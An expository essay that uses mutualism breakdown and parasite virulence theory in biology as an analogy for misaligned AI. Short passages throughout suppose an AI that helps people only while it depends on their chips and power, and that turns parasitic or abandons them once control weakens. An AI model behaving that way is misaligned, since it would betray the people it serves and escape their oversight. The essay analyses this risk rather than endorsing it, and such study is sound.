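# Mutualism breakdown in biology as an analogy for AI turning from benefactor to exploiter

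## The question and the biological terms it uses

Many organisms live in or on another organism and benefit it. Bacteria in the roots of legumes supply the plants with nitrogen, algae inside corals share the products of photosynthesis, and bacteria inside aphids make amino acids that are scarce in the aphids' diet of sap. Biologists call such a relationship a mutualism when both partners benefit. Some mutualisms have lasted for more than a hundred million years. Others have ended because a partner began to do harm, left, or died out. Biologists call any of these endings mutualism breakdown.

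Researchers have begun to use this biology to think about misaligned AI, meaning AI that acts on goals that conflict with what people want. Such an AI could still do people a great deal of good while it needs something from them. If it runs on chips that people make and power that people supply, helping people may be the easiest way to keep getting both. What would end the benefit, and can the history of symbionts, the organisms that live with a host, help answer that?

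Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, describes the hope that people and AI will depend on each other, so the relationship will stay good for both. Mohseni argues that this hope fails as AI grows more capable. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, argue that AI's dependence on people can favour helpful AI, but only where people direct their support to the AI systems that benefit them. Both papers borrow terms that have more exact meanings in biology than in ordinary speech.

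### Symbiont, host and fitness

A symbiont is an organism that lives in close association with another, usually larger organism, called its host. In the AI comparison, the AI is the symbiont and humanity is the host. Symbiosis need not benefit either partner. Hoffmann and Cooper (2024) note in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum* that biologists have historically counted lasting associations as symbioses whatever their effects on the partners, although dictionaries now stress benefit to both.

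Biologists judge whether one partner helps or harms the other by the effect on the other's fitness, which is an organism's success at leaving descendants. Total fitness is hard to observe, so researchers record components of it, such as survival, growth or the number of eggs. Hoffmann and Cooper warn that these components can move in opposite directions. For example, a symbiont might shorten its host's life but increase the number of eggs the host lays early on. A researcher who measured only one of these effects would judge the symbiont harmful or helpful depending on which one it was.

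Mohseni replaces fitness with payoff, a number for how well each population does by its own preferences, because people don't measure their welfare by how many descendants they have. Mohseni uses fitness only when asking which AI variants spread.

A mutualism leaves both partners better off than they would be without each other. *Experimental Evolution as an Underutilized Tool for Studying Beneficial Animal–Microbe Interactions* (Hoang, Morran and Gerardo, 2016) defines this as a net fitness benefit to both host and microbe. In commensalism, one partner gains and the other bears no detectable cost. In parasitism, one partner gains and leaves the other worse off than it would be alone. These are regions of a single scale, the mutualism–parasitism continuum, which runs from benefit to the host to harm. *Microbial evolution and transitions along the parasite–mutualist continuum* (Drew, Stevens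 and King, 2021) collects dozens of cases in which a relationship moved along this scale, some towards benefit and some towards harm.

### A worked example

The table below uses invented numbers. An insect would leave 100 offspring if it had no enemies and no bacteria. Parasitic wasps, which lay their eggs inside the insect, are common in some places and absent from others. A bacterium lives in the insect and takes food the insect would have used to produce 10 offspring. It also makes a toxin that kills every wasp egg. The bacterium can live nowhere else, so it gains from the insect in every row.

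| Wasps | Offspring the toxin saves | Offspring the bacterium costs | Offspring without the bacterium | Offspring with the bacterium | Net effect on the insect | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 60 | 10 | 40 | 90 | +50 | Mutualism |
| Some | 30 | 10 | 70 | 90 | +20 | Mutualism |
| Few | 10 | 10 | 90 | 90 | 0 | Commensalism |
| None | 0 | 10 | 100 | 90 | −10 | Parasitism |

In all four rows, the bacterium eats the same amount, makes the same toxin and has the same genes. Only the number of wasps differs, and this difference changes the bacterium from a mutualist into a parasite.

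A close parallel in nature is the bacterium *Hamiltonella defensa*, which protects aphids from parasitic wasps with the help of a virus that the bacterium carries. Drew and colleagues report that the bacterium harms the aphid where there are no wasps. Hoang and colleagues add that the proportion of aphids with the bacterium falls when the wasps are absent, as one would expect if carriers then leave fewer offspring.

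Other circumstances matter besides enemies. *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, can carry photosynthetic algae, and in the dark, *Hydra* with algae grow more slowly than those without. Nitrogen fertilizer can erase the benefit a legume gets from its root bacteria, because the plant uses less energy to take up the fertilizer than to get nitrogen through the bacteria.

### Better off than what?

In every row of the table, an insect with the bacterium leaves 90 offspring. An observer who counted only these insects' offspring each year would see no change, even if the wasps disappeared and the bacterium went from mutualist to parasite. Only the count for insects without the bacterium would change. The right comparison is therefore with how well off a partner would be if the two had never met, which Mohseni calls the no-interaction baseline.

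Comparing a partner's help with what it gave last year also misleads when the help declines. Drew and colleagues list two experiments in which the root bacteria of legumes evolved to cooperate less. In one, the plants could not choose among bacterial strains, and in the other, the bacteria lived with elevated nitrogen. They still class both relationships as mutualisms because the bacteria still benefit the plants, though less than before. By the same reasoning, an AI that helped people less than it had the year before would not yet be a parasite.

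Mutualism also does not require the partners to share the benefits fairly. The bacterium might gain far more than the insect, and the relationship would still be a mutualism as long as the insect gained something. A test of fairness would also need a common unit for insect offspring and bacterial cell divisions, and it is not clear what that unit would be. One can still care about fairness between people and AI. Mohseni accepts that a standard of fair division would judge some outcomes differently, and does not claim that the no-interaction baseline is right for every purpose. The baseline follows from the hope that people will be better off because of their relationship with AI.

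Removing a partner today is a different test from asking how things would stand if the partner had never arrived. *Understanding mutualism when there is adaptation to the partner* (de Mazancourt, Loreau and Dieckmann, 2005) shows that the degree of benefit depends on whether one allows for adaptation within the relationship. Hoffmann and Cooper describe host "addiction", in which a host comes to depend on a symbiont for a trait that the symbiont has not improved. The host suffers if the symbiont disappears, even though it gained nothing in that trait over ancestors that never carried the symbiont.

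Dependence, meaning how much a partner would lose if the other stopped providing what it does, is therefore weak evidence of mutualism. A society that had lost skills by relying on AI might be ruined by a shutdown and still be worse off with AI than it was before. Mohseni's baseline for humans avoids this problem because it is the payoff people had before AI, when they controlled all resources. The baseline also differs from the disagreement point, which is what people would have if bargaining with an AI failed and can be lower than the baseline.

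### Effects and motives

None of these definitions depends on what either partner wants. A bacterium makes a protective toxin because bacteria with the toxin left more descendants than bacteria without it. Both partners in a mutualism can be selfish in this sense and still benefit.

Many relationships that biologists call mutualisms may not meet the definition. Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026) write in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* that there is little direct evidence that both partners benefit in many symbioses where they appear to, and that selection pushes each partner to extract resources from the other. Researchers usually measure the benefit to the host and assume the benefit to the symbiont.

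Sometimes the host seems to be the exploiter, which biologists call inverted parasitism. Drew and colleagues cite estimates that coral algae replicate in about 3 days outside the coral and about 70 days inside it. The alga *Chlorella* also grows more slowly inside its single-celled host, *Paramecium bursaria*, than outside. The host adjusts the number of algae to the amount of light, possibly by digesting some of them. But growth is only one component of fitness. Inside the host, *Chlorella* escapes its competitors and may escape some of its parasites, so its slow growth doesn't establish whether it loses overall.

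Exploitation may also come first and mutual benefit later. In *The role of exploitation in the establishment of mutualistic microbial symbioses*, Sørensen, Lowe and colleagues (2019) conclude from theory and experiments that exploitation often explains the origin of these symbioses better than mutual benefit from the start. In their account, the host initially gains at the symbiont's expense.

Hoffmann and Cooper warn that the word "manipulation" suggests a harm to the host that researchers have often not measured. *Wolbachia*, a bacterium common in insects, can cause embryos to die when a male that carries it mates with a female that does not. Biologists often call this "manipulation" and label the bacterium a parasite. But theory implies that *Wolbachia* with this effect must raise the fitness of its hosts to spread while it is still rare.

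Mohseni likewise makes no claim about the inner states of AI systems and assumes only that they act as if they pursue goals. On this reading, the claim that an AI benefits people only because it needs them is a prediction that it will stop benefiting them once it no longer needs them, even if it bears them no ill will.

### How symbionts spread and how they change

Symbionts reach new hosts in two ways. In vertical transmission, a symbiont passes from a host to its offspring, as when an aphid mother passes on the bacteria that make amino acids for her. In horizontal transmission, it passes to other hosts through direct contact, water or soil, or on a carrier such as a biting insect. Some symbionts use both routes. The route matters because a symbiont that spreads only vertically needs its host to reproduce, while one that can spread horizontally depends less on the reproduction of any one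 host.

In an evolved shift, a symbiont's effect on its host changes over generations because some variants outreproduce others. Hoffmann and Cooper report that one strain of *Wolbachia* in the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans* went from lowering its hosts' fecundity to raising it within a few decades. Evolution can also make a symbiont more harmful. Drew and colleagues describe an experiment in which *Escherichia coli*, a normally harmless gut bacterium, lived in the inflamed guts of old mice and acquired mutations that may have moved it towards causing disease.

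A conditional switch is a change in an individual's behaviour, within its lifetime, in response to its circumstances. Some microbes, for example, make more or less of a toxin depending on the temperature. The switch doesn't require one variant to replace another, and the behaviour may change back when the circumstances do.

An evolved shift and a conditional switch can look alike, since in either case a helpful symbiont may become harmful. Researchers can often tell them apart by freezing some of the original organisms, letting the rest evolve, and later comparing ancestors with descendants under the same conditions. A difference that persists is likely to be inherited. If the difference vanishes, something other than evolution was responsible.

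Drew and colleagues use "context-dependent" for every shift that happens without evolution. Their examples include symbionts that change their behaviour and symbionts that behave as before in a changed environment. The bacterium in the invented table is of the second kind, so a context-dependent shift need not involve a conditional switch.

For AI, the distinction separates two worries. One is a conditional switch, in which an AI helps people while it needs them and acts differently once it does not. The other is an evolved shift in an AI lineage, a family of systems that share inherited behaviour through common weights or training. Less helpful variants might spread faster than helpful ones until few helpful ones remained, even though no single system had changed its conduct. Lo and Zhao study this evolved shift, and their model does not assume that AI systems reason about human welfare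 or choose to cooperate. Biological evidence for one process is not automatically evidence for the other. For instance, the number of generations a bacterium takes to evolve towards harm is a poor guide to how quickly an individual could switch.

### Earlier comparisons with machines

The comparison with machines is older than the computer. In *Darwin among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863, Samuel Butler supposed that machines would come to rule over people but would "treat us kindly", because they would depend on people as people depend on their animals. He thought people would probably be better off than in their "present wild state", which corresponds to the no-interaction baseline. But the machines would depend entirely on people only until they could reproduce by themselves, and the letter ends with a call to destroy every one of them. Farmer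 and Belin (1990), in *Artificial Life*, likewise described early artificial organisms, such as computer viruses, as dependent on people to create them. They expected people at first to redesign such organisms for "the mutual advantage of both", but thought the organisms could take over their own redesign and might compete with humans as they grew more sophisticated.

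## What mutualisms turn into when they end

In *Pathways to mutualism breakdown*, Sachs and Simms (2006) described three ways a mutualism can end. A partner may turn to parasitism, abandon the relationship and live without the other, or die out. If a mutualism between people and AI failed, an AI that abandoned the relationship would stop helping people, while one that turned to parasitism would keep using their resources.

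Yucca moths provide a well-studied turn to parasitism. They pollinate yucca plants, but some of their descendants eat yucca seeds and no longer pollinate.

Among the bacteria that live on fungus-growing ants and make antibiotics that protect the ants' gardens, some lineages have abandoned the partnership and gone back to living in the environment. *Mutualism breakdown underpins evolutionary rescue in an obligate cross-feeding bacterial consortium* (2025) describes abandonment in the laboratory, between bacteria that needed amino acids from each other to grow. Under stresses that threatened both partners, the bacteria survived by becoming self-sufficient.

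Not every such pair escapes. *Obligate mutualistic cooperation limits evolvability* (2022) reports that paired cultures of interdependent bacteria died out when treated with the antibiotic ampicillin. In nature, a host can replace its symbiont, and the old symbiont can then go extinct because it cannot live outside the host. Drew and colleagues describe cicadas in which fungi descended from insect pathogens took over the metabolic role of an ancient bacterial symbiont that had degenerated.

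*Mutualisms in a changing world* (2010) treats switching to a new partner as a separate process from abandonment. But a host that switches now lives without its old partner, so switching also fits the broader definition of abandonment.

### How a family tree records a breakdown

Most breakdowns happened long before anyone could observe them, so biologists infer them from living species. They compare DNA or protein sequences to build a family tree, or phylogeny, that shows how the species are related. They then label each living species as a mutualist, a parasite or free-living, and use the tree to work out which of these its ancestors probably were.

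Suppose five related bacteria, A to E, are all mutualists except C, which lives freely in the soil. A and B are each other's closest relatives. C is the next closest to that pair, then D, then E. If their common ancestor was a mutualist, the pattern takes only one change, in which C's lineage left its host, but if the ancestor was free-living, it takes at least three. A biologist using parsimony, which means choosing the history with the fewest changes, would therefore record one abandonment. Other methods estimate how fast lineages gain and lose a trait, and can allow for different rates on different branches.

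Drew and colleagues caution that these reconstructions depend heavily on the quality of the tree and become less accurate further back in time. A tree of living species also leaves out lineages with no living descendants, so it can't show a mutualism that ended when both partners went extinct. Biologists can therefore use trees to compare how often mutualists become parasites with how often they abandon mutualism, but not to find out how often mutualisms end in extinction.

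### Bacteria that left their hosts

*Evolutionary Transitions in Bacterial Symbiosis* (Sachs, Skophammer and Regus, 2011) used parsimony to infer 72 changes of lifestyle on a tree of 350 bacterial species. Bacteria left mutualism in only two of these changes, once by becoming parasites and once by abandoning the partnership.

The two endings are better compared with the number of times mutualism began than with the total of 72, because many of the 72 were not mutualisms that could have ended. The total includes 42 occasions on which free-living bacteria first became associated with hosts, and 32 of those associations began as parasitism. Sachs and colleagues report nine origins of mutualism directly from free-living ancestors and three from parasites. Two endings for about a dozen beginnings suggests a higher risk than two out of 72, though the numbers are too small to give a reliable rate.

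One case of each kind also cannot show that bacteria leave more often than they turn to parasitism. The evidence for that comes from 14 well-studied partnerships, for which Sachs and colleagues drew on more detailed trees. They found breakdown in four:

- the antibiotic-producing bacteria of fungus-growing ants
- the *Burkholderia* bacteria in the guts of stinkbugs
- the rhizobia, which fix nitrogen in the roots of legumes
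- *Vibrio fischeri*, which produces light inside bobtail squid.

In all four, the bacteria had abandoned their hosts, and *V. fischeri* had done so at least three times. None of the 14 partnerships showed a turn to parasitism.

In Sachs and colleagues' table of the 14 partnerships, the four that show abandonment are among the seven that involve bacteria able to live outside their hosts. The other seven, none of which shows any breakdown, involve bacteria, or cell structures descended from bacteria, that pass from parent to offspring and have little or no independent life. But a symbiont that cannot live without its host cannot abandon it, so we can't infer from this record what it would do if it could. Likewise, if an AI stays with people while it has no other way to run, we can't infer that it would stay if it had one.

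Yet bacteria that can leave often stay. *Microbial mutualists parted ways with this host plant* (Yoder, 2020) describes a study of wild *Bradyrhizobium*, a group of rhizobia whose mutualism with their host plant had broken down several times. A strong majority of the strains found in close association with the plant still helped it. Little is known about how the strains that leave fare in the soil. According to Sachs and colleagues, *Bradyrhizobium* seem to abandon their hosts when the genes they need for symbiosis decay or disappear, so abandonment can result from losing an ability as well as from gaining one.

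Mutualistic bacteria sometimes become parasites. Drew and colleagues give the example of *Pseudomonas syringae*, a widespread plant parasite that probably evolved from mutualists after acquiring other bacteria's genes for a secretion system, which injects proteins into host cells. But they judge such shifts to be rare and returns to free-living life more frequent.

### Plants that gave up their fungi

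Hosts can also leave a mutualism. Most land plants have arbuscular mycorrhizal fungi in their roots. The fungi spread through the soil and bring the plant phosphorus and other nutrients in exchange for carbon. Werner, Cornelissen and colleagues (2018), in *Symbiont switching and alternative resource acquisition strategies drive mutualism breakdown*, collected records of this partnership for 3,736 seed plant species.

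Werner and colleagues' reconstruction puts the partnership in the common ancestor of seed plants with a likelihood of 99.6%, and most lineages have kept it for more than 350 million years. Plants have lost it completely about 25 times, an estimate that varied with a standard deviation of almost 8 when they repeated the analysis on 100 versions of the evolutionary tree.

Some of the plants that had lost the fungi had other fungi or nitrogen-fixing bacteria in their roots instead. Others got scarce nutrients without a microbial partner, by eating animals, parasitizing plants or fungi, or growing dense clusters of fine roots. A model in which the loss of the fungi and the presence of an alternative evolved together fitted the data far better than one in which they evolved independently. The losses were evolutionarily stable only where the plant had an alternative.

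Some plants have neither the fungi nor a known alternative. In Werner and colleagues' reconstruction, all of these lineages arose within the last 30 million years, while pines switched to another type of fungus more than 200 million years ago. Werner and colleagues suggest that plants without an alternative may soon die out or regain the fungi. Some of these plants may instead have helpful partners that nobody has found yet.

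Werner and colleagues used the cabbage family's order as an example of recent loss without an alternative, but *Helotiales fungi as potential nutritional partners for non-mycorrhizal plants* (2026) cites an estimate that the cabbage family lost the partnership 88 to 97 million years ago. It also dates a loss in the order that includes cacti and beets to 111 to 122 million years ago, and one in the ancestor of rushes and sedges to about 90 million years ago. If the estimate for the cabbage family is right, either plants can do without an alternative for much longer than Werner and colleagues thought, or the family has one that they did not count.

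Researchers can easily confuse these fungi with others or overlook them in a root, but such mistakes are less likely to change the overall pattern. Werner and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they simulated one in four reports of the fungi's presence, and one in four reports of their absence, being wrong. Their count of 25 is a lower bound, since it leaves out plants that dropped only some of these fungi and plants that died out after losing them all.

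The link between leaving and having an alternative does not show which came first. A plant might gain another source of nutrients and then lose its fungi because it no longer needs them, or it might lose the fungi first and survive only because an alternative evolves soon afterwards. Werner and colleagues find that both routes are possible. *Convergent losses of arbuscular mycorrhizal symbiosis in carnivorous plants* (Montero, Freund and Fukushima, 2025) reports that carnivorous plants repeatedly lost the partnership, either before they became carnivorous or at about the same time.

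In all these cases the host left, so the closest parallel is with people who give up AI because they have another way to do its work. The worry about AI is that the symbiont would leave, because an AI with its own supply of chips and power might be able to do without people. The plant data fit the idea that a partner can leave without much loss once it has a replacement, but they don't show whether this holds for symbionts.

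### The yucca moths

Mutualists that became parasites are easier to find among insects that pollinate plants and raise their young on the seeds. Yucca moths and yuccas need each other to reproduce. A female moth lays her eggs in a yucca flower and then pollinates it with tentacles on her mouthparts. Her larvae eat only a small fraction of the developing seeds, so the plant still benefits.

Other yucca moths do not pollinate, and biologists call them cheaters. They lack the tentacles, emerge later in the season, and lay their eggs in fruit instead of flowers. That fruit has grown because a pollinator visited earlier. The cheaters' larvae can eat enough seeds to seriously harm a yucca population.

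Pellmyr, Leebens-Mack and Huth (1996), in *Non-mutualistic yucca moths and their evolutionary consequences*, used a family tree to show that the cheating moths descended from pollinators, which means a mutualism did break down. Later trees indicate that cheating evolved independently at least twice. Segraves and Pellmyr identify the pollinator *Tegeticula cassandra* as the closest relative of one cheater, *T. intermedia*.

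Moths may have stopped pollinating as a side effect of emerging later in the season, rather than because they did better by skipping it. A moth that emerged late would have found fruit where earlier moths found flowers. The seeds in that fruit were a food source that other moths were not using, and there was no longer a flower to pollinate. Pollination would then have been useless to the late moths, so they could have lost the behaviour. The plant still ends up with a parasite, even if selection did not favour cheating at the start.

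The cheaters have not replaced the pollinators either. Marr, Brock and Pellmyr (2001), in *Coexistence of mutualists and antagonists*, studied fruits that contained the larvae of both. Without the pollinators, the cheaters would have no seeds to eat. The original mutualism continues, with a parasite living off the seeds it produces.

Similar cheaters have evolved elsewhere. *Trait matching in a multi‐species geographic mosaic of leafflower plants* reports a non-pollinating moth in 10 of 16 populations of a leafflower plant, always alongside pollinating moths. In *Diversity and metabolic potentials of microbial communities*, genome comparisons show that cheating fig wasps are sister species of the pollinators on the same figs. So although bacterial mutualists rarely become parasites, the same may not be true of every kind of mutualism.

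### Could turns to parasitism be going uncounted?

Sachs and colleagues conclude that their results refute the prediction that mutualisms are vulnerable to takeover by cheaters. But they also suggest that lineages that turn to parasitism might soon die out or change again, leaving few to appear on an evolutionary tree of all bacteria, which would weaken their conclusion. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability* shows that this is possible in theory, because in its model parasitism can be a passing phase and cheating can drive both partners extinct.

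If parasitic descendants arise often but soon go extinct, researchers who sample many closely related strains should find some that still survive. The detailed studies of *Bradyrhizobium* that Sachs and colleagues review sampled this way, and found several lineages that had abandoned mutualism and none that had become parasitic. This is evidence against many undetected shifts to parasitism, but it covers only one group of bacteria.

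One partner may also abandon a mutualism because the other has become parasitic. Werner and colleagues point out that this may be why some plants left their fungi for other partners. A family tree of the plants would show the switch but not the reason for it.

Misclassification is harder to rule out. Sachs and colleagues took a single label for each species from an earlier review, although a bacterium may help its host in one place and harm it in another. They argue that most well-studied bacteria clearly belong in one category. Still, labeling a parasite as a mutualist could hide a turn to parasitism, and the opposite error could suggest one that never happened. Their tree also covers a sparse and probably biased sample, because it includes only bacteria with sequenced genomes.

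The evidence supports the claim that bacterial symbionts leave more often than they become parasites, but it doesn't support a specific figure for how much more often.

### Does cheating pay?

There is a theoretical reason to expect more shifts from mutualism to parasitism than the phylogenetic trees show. Providing a service usually takes resources, so a partner that provides less but still receives everything it did before should leave more descendants. Sørensen and colleagues describe this as a tragedy of the commons, in which the immediate gain from cheating outweighs the long-term benefit of cooperation. Steidinger and Bever (2014) say in *The Coexistence of Hosts with Different Abilities to Discriminate against Cheater Partners* that cheating and discrimination against cheaters are both ubiquitous in mutualisms.

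Frederickson (2017) replies in *Mutualisms are not on the verge of breakdown* that few partners have been shown to gain by cheating. *Cheaters must prosper* (2015) compares the theory with the evidence and finds many observations of low-quality partners but very little fitness data to show that any of them are cheaters.

Much of the dispute is over what counts as cheating. By the stricter definition, a partner cheats only if it gains from giving less. Suppose one strain of rhizobia gives its plant plenty of nitrogen and leaves 1,000 descendants, while another gives half as much. If the second strain leaves 800 descendants, it is a poor partner but not a cheater, and selection will tend to remove it. If it leaves 1,200, it is a cheater and will tend to spread. A researcher who measures only the plant's growth cannot tell these cases apart, because the plant does equally badly in both.

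The stricter definition is the right one for predicting breakdown, since a variant that loses by giving less will not take over. But proven cheaters may be scarce because researchers have rarely measured the symbiont's fitness, or because hosts penalize symbionts that would otherwise gain by giving less. If penalties are the reason, the mutualism would look free of conflict only while they worked, and studying healthy mutualisms would not show what would happen without them. Similarly, an AI's good record under human control might not continue after that control weakened.

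### A model of moves in both directions

Most theoretical work on mutualism is about how it arises or how it survives cheaters. In *From friend to foe and back*, Jäger, Schurr and Allhoff (2025) modelled shifts in both directions between mutualism and parasitism, which they call antagonism.

Two traits evolve in the model. One is the partner's net effect on the host in each interaction, *β*, which is positive when the partner helps and negative when it harms. The other is the host's discrimination ability, *α*, which is how strongly the host adjusts its interactions to the partner's effect. Together they determine how often the two interact:

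*f* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*αβ*))

If *α* is zero, the frequency *f* is one half whatever the partner does. As *α* rises, the host interacts more with helpful partners and less with harmful ones. The partner's fitness gain is *f* multiplied by its gain per interaction. With the model's standard values, that is *f* × (3.2 − 0.6*β*), so each unit of benefit to the host lowers the partner's gain per interaction by 0.6. The table gives the partner's fitness gain in four cases.

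| Host's discrimination (*α*) | Effect on host (*β*) | Interaction frequency (*f*) | Partner's fitness gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 (helps) | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| 0 | −1 (harms) | 0.50 | 1.90 |
| 2 | +1 (helps) | 0.88 | 2.29 |
| 2 | −1 (harms) | 0.12 | 0.45 |

Without discrimination, the harmful partner does better. With enough discrimination, the helpful partner does much better.

Discrimination itself reduces the host's fitness, however. The host's fitness gain is *fβ* − 0.1*α*, so discrimination has a net benefit only if the partner helps or harms the host enough. When the partner has almost no effect, selection reduces the host's discrimination, and the partner then evolves towards harm. The model therefore has two stable endpoints, one where the partner helps and the host discriminates strongly, and one where the partner harms the host and the host discriminates little.

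Where a relationship ends up depends on where it starts and on how fast each side evolves. If the partner evolves 20 times as fast as the host, the host must start with a discrimination ability of about 0.55, or the partner will become harmful before the host can respond. Jäger and colleagues note that microbes usually do evolve faster than their hosts. But a host that evolves very fast quickly loses its discrimination when a harmful partner becomes nearly harmless, which almost rules out a lasting change from antagonism to mutualism. A harmful partner can also become helpful for a while and then turn harmful again.

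A mutualism that has settled at the helpful endpoint can still collapse if costs rise. If the partner's cost of providing its service rises from the standard 0.6 to about 0.8, the helpful endpoint disappears and only the harmful one remains. The same happens if the host's cost of discrimination rises from 0.1 to about 0.26. Lowering the cost restores the helpful endpoint but not the mutualism, because by then the two species have evolved to the harmful endpoint, which is also stable.

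No experiment has yet tested for such a tipping point. In experiments, rhizobia evolved to cooperate less under elevated nitrogen, which fits the model, but the researchers did not raise the nitrogen in steps or check whether cooperation returned after they removed it.

The model also cannot explain why abandonment seems more common than parasitism, because parasitism is the only form of breakdown it allows. The partner always gains from interacting with the host, so it never does better by leaving, and the model does not track population sizes, so neither species can die out.

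## How a symbiont's route of transmission affects the harm it does

Jäger and colleagues' model also leaves out how a symbiont gets from one host to the next. This matters because a symbiont that can infect unrelated hosts depends less on any one of them. Most research on such symbionts comes from the study of disease, where biologists have long asked why a parasite would harm a host it needs.

### Why parasites need not become harmless

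Biologists once expected parasites to become harmless in time, because a parasite that kills its host loses its food and shelter. The reasoning resembles the hope that an AI would not harm people while it depends on them. *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution* describes how biologists began to doubt their expectation about parasites in the mid-20th century, when they considered competition among strains of the same parasite. Suppose one strain leaves its host healthy and infects two new hosts, while another infects five new hosts and then kills the one it is in. The deadly strain will soon outnumber the harmless one, even if the parasite species later runs short of hosts.

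The old view was replaced by trade-off theory, which *The adaptive evolution of virulence* traces to Anderson and May, who used it to explain data on myxomatosis, a disease of rabbits. According to *Death is overrated*, the theory was meant to explain both why parasites harm their hosts at all and why they don't harm them more.

Selection favours harm to the host only when the harm comes with faster spread. Killing the host is never an advantage in itself, according to *Assessing the risk of vaccine-driven virulence evolution in SARS-CoV-2*. The damage sometimes helps the parasite spread, as when a virus makes its host cough, and is sometimes a by-product, because a virus cannot multiply without destroying cells.

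### The trade-off in numbers

Biologists often measure a parasite's success by its basic reproduction number, R0, which is how many new hosts one infected host infects when all the others are susceptible:

R0 = *β* / (*μ* + *v* + *ρ*)

Here *β* is the number of new infections the host causes per day. The three terms below the line are the rates at which infections end. *μ* is the host's death rate from other causes, *v* is virulence, the extra death rate from the infection, and *ρ* is the recovery rate. The average length of an infection is one divided by their sum, so if infections end at a rate of 0.4 per day, the average infection lasts 2.5 days.

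Trade-off theory assumes that a parasite has to take more from its host to spread faster. If virulence could fall without affecting anything else, the parasite would do best with none. If *β* = *b*√*v*, where *b* is a constant, a strain must be four times as virulent to spread twice as fast. The table uses this formula with *b* = 10 and a recovery rate of 0.1.

| Virulence (*v*) | New infections per day (*β*) | Days an infection lasts if *μ* = 0.1 | R0 if *μ* = 0.1 | R0 if *μ* = 0.3 |
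|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 7.5 |
| 0.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 10.5 | 7.9 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 1.0 | 8.9 | 7.5 |

When *μ* is 0.1, the strain in the table with a virulence of 0.2 does best. The mildest strain has the most time to spread but spreads slowly, while the deadliest spreads quickly but has little time. Setting the slope of R0 with respect to *v* to zero shows that R0 is highest when *v* = *μ* + *ρ*, which is 0.2 when both rates are 0.1.

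If *μ* rises to 0.3, the best virulence rises to 0.4. The parasite gains less by sparing a host that will probably die soon of something else, or one that will soon recover, because the infection ends either way.

In this model the change evolves, because the strains whose virulence is closest to the best level for the symbiont spread fastest. A symbiont can also switch its behavior when its future with the host looks short, as some viruses of bacteria do when they leave damaged hosts. An AI might likewise have less reason to protect people if it expected to lose access to their resources soon.

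### How the shape of the trade-off matters

Because of the square root in the example, each further increase in virulence adds less to spread than the last. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* stresses how much the result depends on this. If spread instead rises in direct proportion to virulence, the parasite evolves towards the greatest virulence it can reach.

Replacing the square root with a general power, so that *β* = *bvⁿ*, shows why. For *n* between 0 and 1, the best virulence is *n*(*μ* + *ρ*)/(1 − *n*). With *μ* and *ρ* both at 0.1, this is about 0.07 when *n* is 0.25, 0.2 when *n* is 0.5, and 0.6 when *n* is 0.75. When *n* reaches 1, there is no best value because a more virulent strain always does better.

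Virulence can also affect recovery. A parasite that multiplies faster may be harder for the host to clear, in which case the recovery rate *ρ* falls as virulence *v* rises. *Do pathogens always evolve to be less virulent?* gives the formula with both transmission and recovery as functions of virulence. Higher virulence can then benefit the parasite through faster spread and slower host recovery, but it also kills the host sooner.

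Even if we know that a parasite needs its host alive, we can't predict how much harm it will do without also knowing how much it gains from each extra bit of harm. That gain is hard to measure.

### Myxoma virus in rabbits

The best-known case in nature is the myxoma virus, which causes myxomatosis. Australia released it in 1950 to control European rabbits, and the original strain killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years, most of the strains that researchers collected in the field were less deadly, but the most common ones still killed well over half of the laboratory rabbits infected with them.

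Mosquitoes carry the virus between rabbits, so a rabbit that dies quickly leaves them little time to pick it up. But a rabbit with a very mild strain soon recovers and stops being infectious. *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* notes that biologists first described the trade-off in this disease as one between virulence and recovery, and only later found evidence that faster transmission also came with a shorter infection.

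The decline in virulence did not last. Wild rabbits evolved resistance, and in later decades some field strains were again highly lethal to laboratory rabbits. Laboratory rabbits had not evolved alongside the virus, so the increase in lethality came from changes in the virus.

Trade-off theory can explain this reversal. A resistant rabbit clears a mild infection sooner, which raises *ρ*. In the worked example, raising *ρ* from 0.1 to 0.3 moves the best virulence from 0.2 to 0.4, as the same rise in *μ* did. Resistance also protects the rabbits, so a strain that is deadlier in the laboratory does not necessarily kill more rabbits in the wild.

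Myxoma virus never benefited rabbits, so its history can help explain how much harm a parasite does, but not why a mutualist would become a parasite. The history is evidence against the idea that harm steadily declines as host and symbiont adapt to each other.

### Several strains in one host

The formula for R0 assumes that only one strain lives in the host. If several strains share a host, a strain that exploits the host less may only leave more resources for its competitors.

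Suppose a host infects 100 others before it dies if it carries only a restrained strain, and 60 if it carries only a greedy one. A host that carries both infects 80, but the greedy strain multiplies three times as fast, so it accounts for 60 of them and the restrained strain for 20. Sharing a host therefore cuts the restrained strain's new infections from 100 to 20 but leaves the greedy strain's at 60. If half of each strain's infections are in shared hosts, both average 60 new infections. If more than half are, the greedy strain's share of infections grows, even though hosts with only the restrained strain produce the most new infections.

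Frank, in *A kin selection model for the evolution of virulence*, relates the predicted level of virulence to how closely related the parasites in a host are. Copies of a single parasite share the benefit of a longer-lived host, so selection can favor restraint, but among unrelated parasites the benefit of one parasite's restraint goes largely to others. *Models of Parasite Virulence* (1996) describes the restrained strategy as prudent exploitation, in which the parasite still takes from its host, but slowly enough to keep it useful.

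Competition within a host could also erode a mutualism. *Experimental Evidence for the Evolution of Cheating in an Algal:Invertebrate Symbiosis* (Wilcox, Sloan and Bissel) applies this idea to algae that live in invertebrates. In theory, mutation and competition among the algae in a single host can produce strains that cheat. The risk is higher when each generation of hosts picks up its algae from the environment, because the algae's success then depends little on their host's.

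Competition can also change the effect of a short host life. If hosts die young, fewer live long enough to pick up a second strain, so strains compete less within each host. This favours restraint, even though a host's short future favours harm. Which effect is larger depends on how often strains share hosts.

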